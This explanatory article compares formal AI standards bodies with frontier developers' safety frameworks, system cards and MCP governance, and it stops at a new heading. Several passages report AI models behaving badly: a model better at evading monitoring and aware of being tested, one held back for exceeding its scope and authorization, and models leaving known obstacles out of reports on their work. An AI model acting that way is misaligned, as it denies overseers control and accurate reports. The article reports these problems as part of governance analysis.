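# Formal standards bodies for AI systems and the informal norms set by frontier AI developers

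## What standards are and who writes them for AI

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Standards are why a bank card works in another bank's cash machine and a new tyre fits an old wheel. Most standards concern manufactured goods. Work on standards for artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2017, before most governments had an AI strategy, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023).

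Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules that matter most for the strongest AI systems, in safety policies that each company sets for itself, publishes and can revise. These rules exist alongside those that committees of national delegates write by consensus. People use the word "standard" for both, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### What counts as a standard

Under a narrow definition, a text counts as a standard only if the parties involved agreed on it by consensus and a recognised body then approved it. It must also contain rules, guidelines or characteristics that many people can use again and again. This definition comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide remains in force after a review that ended in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2004). Roberts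 and Ziosi quote the definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on interviews with 50 AI standards experts.

Roberts and Ziosi also give a broader definition, from a 2011 book by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. It defines international standards as rules from expert bodies that prescribe the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product, whether de jure (by formal right) or de facto (in actual use). This definition doesn't require consensus or a recognised body, so a safety test published by an industry group can be a standard under it but not under Guide 2. Roberts and Ziosi choose the narrow definition, arguing that the broad one covers too many different documents to study together.

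A formal standard is a document of rules or test methods that a recognised standards body has approved by consensus. A standards body is an organisation with set procedures for drafting and approving such documents. A de facto norm is a practice that most of an industry follows, or that others expect it to follow, though no recognised body has adopted it. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, give Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc as examples of specifications that became dominant through market choice. They also point out that standards are more explicit than most social norms. The safety policies of AI developers fall somewhere in between, because each policy is a written text, but the practice of having one, and the expectation that a serious company will, is a norm.

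A standard is formal because of the procedure used to develop it, not because a government issued it. Most product standards come from private organisations in which firms and other interested parties cooperate voluntarily. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) ties the label "international standard" to principles agreed by a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee, including transparency, openness and consensus. By that test, a specification from a closed group of companies may fall outside the formal system even if it serves its purpose well.

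People have to obey laws, whereas a standard is voluntary until a law adopts it as its technical basis, which happens often. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), describes a regulation as a document of binding legislative rules that an authority adopts. Some documents called standards are also binding. The US federal "standard" for child car seats, for example, is in effect binding law. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that it runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies even the temperature at which testers must wash the dummy's clothes (71 to 82 °C).

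Finally, guidance consists of recommendations that a government agency, a company or a trade group can issue without anyone's consent, and that readers may ignore. The boundary between guidance and standards is loose, because standards bodies also publish documents that contain only recommendations. Under Guide 2, these count as standards if they have gone through the procedure. It therefore helps to ask two separate questions about any AI document: who approved it, and whether anyone has to follow it.

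### Four kinds of standard

A management system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes and does not set a performance level for its products. A familiar example is ISO 9001, on quality management. A bakery certified under it has shown an auditor that it keeps records, traces faults and corrects them, but the certificate does not show that its bread is good. The AI counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign roles, run a risk process and keep improving it, as ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains.

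A product performance standard, by contrast, covers the product itself. A factory can keep good records and still make a gas stove that leaks. Büthe and Mattli use the example of a gas stove to show why buyers look for compliance even where no law requires it, because buyers want to know that the oven's heat will not make the parts expand until gas leaks out.

Test method standards specify how to measure something and need not include a pass mark. For example, a standard for crash-test dummies gives their height, their weight and where the sensors go, so that two laboratories crashing the same car should get comparable numbers. When Büthe and Mattli wrote, US and European regulators used different dummies, so manufacturers had to run at least two sets of tests to sell the same car in both markets. Performance standards depend on test methods, because a required level means little until people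 agree how to measure it.

Interoperability standards let products from different makers work together, such as bank cards and card readers. They can also matter for safety. When fire destroyed much of Baltimore early in the twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York but largely stood idle because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

Companies have their own reasons to adopt interoperability standards, since a product that can't connect to others is hard to sell. AI developers have little such reason, because their models rarely need to work together. Roberts and Ziosi find that most AI standards address harm to other people or differences between countries' rules, and that companies typically need pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their reputation, to adopt standards against harm. This partly explains why AI developers have been slower to join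 standards committees than, say, makers of network equipment.

### Who the standards bodies are

ISO and IEC account for 85 percent of international standards for the design or performance of manufactured goods, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). ISO's 173 members are national standards bodies, one per country; companies and individuals cannot join. Some members are government departments, while others, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), are private.

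IEC does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. It reached 167 countries and 23,333 experts in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Digital Watch's *International Electrotechnical Commission* explains that member countries take part through national committees and have one vote each. Of the 166 countries that IEC counted in 2024, 77 were affiliates rather than full members. IEC's *Growing participation* describes the affiliate programme, which is free and for developing countries.

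ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually called SC 42. It was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee for information technology. ANSI provides the secretariat. ITU counted 48 participating national members in 2025. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was preparing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the government of Luxembourg. Outside organisations can follow the work as liaisons, and ISO lists Consumers International, the European Commission and the AI benchmarking group MLCommons among them.

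Countries vote on formal standards, but the people who draft them mostly work in industry. Several people interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi said that some established technology companies have great influence in the AI committees, partly because they can place staff in several national delegations at once. The same interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. If so, the companies that know the strongest models best have had little part in writing formal standards for them. This evidence comes only from interviews, though, because standards bodies publish very little about who drafts what.

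Europe has its own standards bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. They have 43 national members from 34 countries, including the whole European Union (EU), according to CEN-CENELEC. In 2021 they set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which has more than 300 experts and a Danish secretariat. Its job is to adopt international standards, including SC 42's, where these suit Europe, and to write new ones to support EU law, above all the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to Portail Qualité, the committee had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 under way.

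The EU recognises one more standards body, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which companies can join directly. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries, including universities, public authorities and firms of all sizes. In January 2026 it released EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems (ETSI, 2026).

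The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also belong. Its AI standards deal mostly with the use of AI in telecommunications networks.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that lets individual engineers take part in writing standards. Its standards arm, IEEE SA, runs each project on one of two tracks, where either individuals or organisations vote. On the individual track, participants may not act on behalf of an employer or any other organisation. Among the membership models of bodies that write AI standards, this is among the furthest from ISO's, which allows one member per country.

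The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the Department of Commerce rather than a membership organisation, and ANSI, not NIST, represents the United States in ISO. In 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance. It also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that are open to wider public comment before they reach the standards committees. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department formed in June 2025 from its former AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests advanced models in voluntary cooperation with the companies that build them. Its methods can influence a formal standard, but they become one only if a standards body adopts them.

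### Who decides whether a new model is safe enough

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model can lose that status within a year as more capable ones appear. Frontier developers are the companies that train such models.

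Developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model software with a hidden flaw and see whether it can break in. Developers also use safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how customers use it and limiting who gets access. They also guard a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, because anyone who steals them has a copy of the model.

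A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they trigger. The framework requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a specified level of dangerous ability.

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is much better at biology than its last one, and must decide whether it is safe enough to release. Under a company policy, the developer's staff choose the evaluations, run them, and compare the results with a threshold the company wrote. The company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards suffice. Outside testers may examine the model, but the company decides how much their findings count. The company also interprets unclear results and can rewrite the threshold.

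A formal standard with a test method and a pass mark would move several of these steps outside the company. A committee would set the test and the required level in advance, and national bodies would vote on the text. The developer or an independent laboratory would run the test, and an outside auditor could check the result. The company would still decide whether to release the model, and could release one that had failed unless a law or contract prohibited it, but it could not change the pass mark alone. A management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 requires much less. The auditor confirms that the company has a process for managing its risks, but the company still judges the model.

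It is much less clear who would choose the pass mark. The measurements and tests for a child's car seat are well understood, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that industry-led committees handle such problems well. Deciding how much risk of helping someone make a pathogen is tolerable in return for a better research tool is a judgement about values as much as engineering. According to ISO, it and IEC hold that their standards may support public policy but should not set it, because that is the role of governments. If this principle were followed strictly, a committee could decide how to measure a model's danger, while a government would decide how much danger to accept.

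## How a developer's own practice becomes an industry norm

Twitter introduced verification marks for accounts, and Facebook and Instagram later adopted them. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, cites this as an example of how one company's practice often becomes an industry norm. Sometimes a law follows, as when the EU and India required complaint systems that social media platforms already ran voluntarily. AI developers have followed much the same sequence with their frontier safety frameworks since 2023.

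### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic (2026) says it intended the policy as an example that others might draw on when writing their own.

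OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* came three months later, on 18 December 2023. It too limited development and deployment according to a model's level of risk, and it set up a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the decisions, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Google DeepMind followed with *The Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, according to that document's version history.

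Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework six days before the Paris summit began. The Seoul commitments turned a practice of three companies into something governments and customers could expect of any serious developer. However, each company could choose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise with a strict framework or a loose one.

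The companies also borrowed from each other's texts. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, the internal documents it bases release decisions on, parallel a change that Anthropic had made. In another footnote, it credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Google DeepMind's current framework refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a scale of security levels from the research institute RAND to describe the protection of model weights.

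Much of the remaining exchange goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It publishes technical reports on managing the risks of frontier models. OpenAI says it uses feedback from the Forum, among others, to decide which capabilities to track, and Google DeepMind cites the Forum's reports as background to its framework. None of this guidance is a formal standard yet. At a February 2026 panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, said that the field had begun to converge on a set of best practices that should now become formal standards.

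How far have they converged, though? The frameworks of the three companies that started the practice are the natural place to check.

### Three frameworks compared

The versions in use are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. In November, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework's thresholds to new models.

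All three cover "misaligned" models to some degree, meaning models that act on goals their developer did not intend.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
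| Thresholds | Four, two of them for weapons | "High" and "Critical" in each category | "Critical capability levels", with lower "tracked" levels for weapons and misalignment |
| Safeguards triggered | Named protections for weapons risks; monitoring, security research and published risk reports for the rest | High: before release. Critical: during development as well | A recommended security level, plus a review of the remaining risk before release |
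| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Allowance for competitors | Duty to delay applies only to models that could automate AI research, and only in some competitive situations | May lower safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them | Counts other public models when judging how much risk its own adds |

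The companies agree most closely on biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns help to "novices" with basic relevant training, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model that crossed one of these thresholds would probably be near the other two.

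The lists differ in other areas. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its risk reports can cover dangers that its policy doesn't list. Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold, which it calls exploratory, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now deals with it through other policies. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because studying them fully requires access to classified information.

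The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research are harder to reconcile. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical is that a model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled rate of progress, meaning two years' progress in one, that is plausibly due to automation. If AI would normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a doubled rate would give 9 × 9, or 81. Google DeepMind only requires that progress accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. A model that tripled the pace of research would probably meet Anthropic's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to decide what "substantially" means.

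Anthropic itself has struggled with this definition. It rewrote the threshold in April 2026 because readers could take the original to mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. A second rewrite in July excluded a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays flat because other sources of progress are declining.

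None of the three companies has a fixed pass mark. OpenAI treats preset scores on automated tests as signs that a threshold may be near, and its Safety Advisory Group then makes what the company calls a holistic judgement. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" in a similar way. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often. It now asks for a strong argument that risk is under control. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, for any model that reaches a critical level, and OpenAI adopted safety cases in 2026. This shared reliance on argument may be the companies' most important convergence. It lets developers use the best evidence available at the time, but outsiders checking the result have to assess an argument rather than compare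 a score with a pass mark.

For weapons risks, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, access controls, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft. Its policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, and these go further. For models that could help with novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, which it does not promise to reach on its own. Google DeepMind similarly recommends level 4 for a model that could replace any of its teams of AI researchers at comparable cost, but adds that the whole field must adopt this level of security.

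OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for Critical models after it had warned that one of its own models might have Critical capabilities. The 2025 framework requires a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It left those safeguards unspecified, and OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models got that far. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and the company was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that Astra did meet the threshold and covered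 the safeguards required.

### Who decides, and what competitors have to do with it

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they name makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can act without it, since the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

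At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps elect the board. Both must explicitly approve the decision if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks. Google DeepMind's framework does not identify who makes the decision, so outsiders cannot easily tell whom to hold responsible.

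All three companies make some allowance for what their competitors do. If another developer released a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own safeguards. It would have to rigorously confirm the situation, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind would take the other model into account when estimating how much risk its own model added, and might accept weaker protection. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections whatever others do, but it has not promised to delay a new model if those protections prove too weak.

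Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. When competitors are close and some lack strong safety measures, Anthropic has no duty to delay, although it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover.

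The argument for these clauses has merit. If a dangerous tool is already freely available, one company's safeguards do little to stop people from getting it, and a careful company that stops may leave the market to careless ones. But every developer can make the same argument. Five developers could each conclude that their own model adds little to the risk from the other four, while the total risk is far beyond what any of them would accept alone. Anthropic partly recognises this by promising to say so when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. A formal standard avoids this problem, at least on paper, because its requirements do not depend on how competitors perform, just as a car maker does not get an easier crash test when a competitor's car fails.

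### How common the practices are, and whether companies follow them

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI. All 12 had provisions on accountability and on updating the policy. Nine covered how often to run evaluations, and eight had conditions for halting development plans. Only seven addressed capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. Without it, a low score may only reflect a lack of effort by the testers.

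The most widely shared elements concern procedure, while those that could stop a release or reveal that a model is dangerous are less common. The count also overstates how much the companies have in common, because it records whether an element is present but not how strict it is. Anthropic, for instance, is among the eight companies with conditions for halting, but its conditions now depend partly on other companies.

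Evidence on whether developers keep to their frameworks comes mostly from the developers themselves. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reviewed its own record and reported four shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although the policy arguably required it to. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the policy's safety margin, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous.

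Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems plausible for a delay of three days but is harder to judge for the missing techniques. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous rule and dropped the specific margin. These changes were sensible, because the shorter interval had pushed staff into frequent, shallow testing and nobody knew how to predict the margin with confidence. But Anthropic could change the targets it had missed without asking anyone outside the company. It now plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, though the review will cover procedure and not whether the decisions were right.

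### System cards, outside tests and rules of behaviour

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests of the model and their results. The format grew out of the model card, which Gupta compares to a nutrition label. System cards can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to get around the model's safeguards, false statements, mental health and deception, among other topics. It includes 28 pages on how well other systems can monitor the model's reasoning.

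Developers do publish unflattering results in these cards. In the card for its next release, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, as the commentator thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But the developer alone decides what goes in its card. Gupta found the same weakness in 2024 at Meta, which had described the training data for the first version of its Llama model but not for the second. Readers also can't easily compare two cards if each developer picks its own tests.

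Outside testing before release is a looser norm. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception. Developers' written commitments are weaker than this practice. OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation if the company thinks a release warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible", and Google DeepMind may involve outsiders where it sees fit.

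Anthropic has written the most detailed rules, but they cover reviews of its periodic risk reports, not tests of each model. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and need the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic calls the arrangement an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

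Developers have also begun to publish documents that set out how a model should behave, such as which requests it should refuse and whose instructions come first. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. These documents started as guides for training, but developers are beginning to use them in safety work as well. OpenAI's framework lists adherence to a detailed Model Spec among the safeguards that could support a claim that a model is safe. Anthropic plans to search records of its development work for training data or processes that are inconsistent with the constitution.

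Unlike most frameworks, these documents let anyone with access to a model check whether it behaves as its developer promised. However, each document sets out values the company chose itself, so passing such a test shows that the model is consistent with its developer's wishes, not that anyone else would find those wishes acceptable.

### Two decisions in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

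The old thresholds were also becoming hard to apply. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new version also requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

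In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its strongest model. Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026) attributed the decision to security concerns. OpenAI's own explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

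Those requirements followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes, the closed environments where it trains and tests models, to contain a highly capable model. It also briefly paused training its strongest systems and cut off their internet access before resuming, according to Bloomberg.

These episodes are different kinds of event, not simply one company lowering its standards and another raising them. Anthropic changed a written promise, with no particular model at issue, while OpenAI held back a specific model, apparently without any published rule that required it to. OpenAI's framework lists following instructions as something that can help show a model is safe, but sets no minimum score. OpenAI's stated reasons also don't give a score that GPT-6.1 missed or that GPT-6.2 had to reach. According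 to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, but an outsider can't tell.

Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that the text of a framework is a poor guide to how a company will decide. OpenAI accepted a delay during fierce competition with Anthropic, which counts in favour of voluntary norms. But OpenAI also had the discretion to go ahead.

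### When a company's paperwork fills in the law

Voluntary norms matter more once laws build on them. GovAI notes that frontier safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. For now, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties separately from its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents.

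Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that companies can end up writing the law's content without anyone intending it, because laws on AI use general terms such as "accuracy", "robustness" and "human oversight" and leave standards bodies or regulators to define them. When the definitions are late or never come, companies still have to document that they comply, so they decide for themselves what the terms mean. If a dispute later reaches a court, the company's documentation may be the only detailed account of what compliance involves. On this argument, the court is likely to start from that documentation and so judge the company by a standard the company wrote.

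The article gives the hypothetical example of a government agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud. If no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations, the agency or its supplier will pick one. In a real case, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and no outside benchmark forced it to stop before the harm built up. American employment law is a more hopeful example. The law against hiring discrimination does not define a fair test, but federal agencies did in 1978, in guidelines that covered how to compare pass rates between groups and how to show that a test predicts job performance. However, they wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, and nobody has produced an equivalent for AI hiring tools.

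Just Security mainly blames a gap between engineers, who think about how systems fail, and lawyers, who think about who is responsible. Few people are fluent in both fields. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to be accurate, secure and subject to human oversight, but doesn't say what to do if people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system. The article recommends that lawyers and engineers draft such provisions together from the start.

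The argument is weakest at its last step. The article does not cite a court that has adopted a company's documentation as the meaning of a law, and it concedes that what companies write may not survive a judge's review. The Dutch scandal shows the harm that can come from having no benchmark, not from having one that the company wrote. Even so, the earlier steps are convincing, and they also apply to frontier models. Just Security's test for any rule is whether a regulator could use it to judge a company by something other than the company's own choices. Much of the language in the frameworks would fail this test. OpenAI undertakes to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks and Google DeepMind to reduce them to an "acceptable level", and each company decides what is sufficient or acceptable.

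There is still a good case for letting developers write the rules first. They have the models, and some of what they have learned could hardly have come from anywhere else. If a committee had turned Anthropic's 2023 policy into a formal standard, it would have locked in a testing interval that produced worse tests and a safety margin that nobody could measure. Safety standards usually trail products anyway, as Qualcomm executive Etienne Chaponniere pointed out on the panel with Meserole. OpenAI intends to develop industry standards with other leading developers now, "with or without government support".

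The case for basing norms on developers' own practice is strongest for methods. Developers know better than anyone how to draw out a model's capabilities and how quickly a given test goes out of date, and other experts can check their work. The case is much weaker for deciding how much danger to accept, because running the models gives a company no special insight into that question and it has a commercial reason to be lenient. Gupta similarly concluded in 2024 that industry practice is a useful source for regulators but no substitute for enforceable rules.

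## How technical specifications spread through industry consortia

A technical specification becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, which economists call a network effect. It can therefore spread without the imitation and government requests that led companies to adopt safety frameworks. Once one specification has a clear lead, even companies that preferred another design tend to switch to it, and it becomes a de facto norm.

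Companies often develop or maintain technical specifications through a consortium, a group of organisations that sets its own rules on who may join and who makes decisions.

### The Model Context Protocol

A language model can't check a calendar or look up an order without a connection to the software that holds the data. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for these connections. A calendar company, for instance, sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the available actions (such as "create an event") and the information each one needs. The model picks an action from the list, the AI application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

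Before MCP, developers had to build a separate connection for each pairing of a model with a tool. *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」*, from the Japanese technology news site ITmedia, explains that n models and m tools need n × m connections without a common format, but ideally only n + m with one. For 10 models and 1,000 tools, that is 1,010 connections instead of 10,000.

Competitors therefore had good reason to adopt Anthropic's format, because with a rival protocol they would have been asking toolmakers to do their work twice. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that used MCP a year after its release. Huawei and Alibaba built MCP into platforms they launched in September 2026, according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition*, although Huawei's platform runs entirely on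 its own chips.

Anthropic counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Model Context Protocol's software kits in December 2025. ITmedia reported that Anthropic's count had risen to more than 700 million in November 2026. Deepak Gupta's *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives a separate count of about 656 million in 30 days for the two main programming languages, so the scale is probably right. Downloads overstate use, though, because automated systems often download the same package again each time they rebuild a program.

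Figures on actual use also show fast growth. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP requests in August 2026 as in January, though a low starting point may explain much of the increase. Use also seems concentrated in a few servers. In December 2026, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* listed 78,140 servers but had installation figures for only 24,806, and ten of those accounted for about 65 percent of measured installations.

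### Who approves changes to it

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Agentic AI Foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts software projects on which competing companies rely. According to Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, founding "platinum" membership cost $350,000, and eight companies paid it. Each of the eight has a seat on the committee that reviews new projects. The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 members by October 2026.

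Membership doesn't come with a vote on the protocol itself. Under the rules on the Model Context Protocol website, a group of Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposed changes. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. Seats belong to individuals, and none are reserved for companies. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules, and each change needs approval from a Linux Foundation company and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers.

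Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. ITmedia identified David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP, as an Anthropic employee in September 2026, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog did the same for Den Delimarsky when he took up the role in April. Anthropic has donated the protocol, but its employees still make the final decisions about what goes into it. The company said at the time of the donation that the governance model would not change.

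The main restraint on Anthropic is the licence, which lets anyone copy and modify the specification. If the Lead Maintainers changed it to favour Claude, competitors could continue with their own version. They would probably do this only after a serious abuse, since two versions would bring back the incompatibility that MCP removed.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers plan to publish a new version every six months, starting in March 2027. New features must be final two and a half months before each release, and only critical fixes can go in during the last month. The protocol's blog explained in November 2026 that a late proposal waits for the next release.

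### Why a company gives up control

Anthropic makes its money from its models, and each new MCP server gives Claude more tools to use. The same server also helps ChatGPT, but Anthropic still gains more from a large shared collection of tools than from a small one of its own. Competitors are more likely to contribute if they trust that the owner won't later charge fees or change the specification to suit its own products. Transferring the specification to a neutral host gives them more reason to trust this.

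Trust matters even more when a specification covers evidence. In August 2026 the security company OPAQUE gave the Linux Foundation TRACE, a specification for tamper-evident records of what AI agents did and which policies applied to them. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique argued that such evidence only works as a standard if the vendor producing it doesn't control it (Linux Foundation, 2026).

AI Central argues that MCP spread because companies could adopt it without paying a fee, obtaining a certificate or maintaining a relationship with Anthropic, and that Anthropic therefore has no authority over how they use it. One drawback is that a developer can use MCP to connect a model to a company's bank account without showing anyone that the arrangement is safe.

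### C2PA and the origin of content

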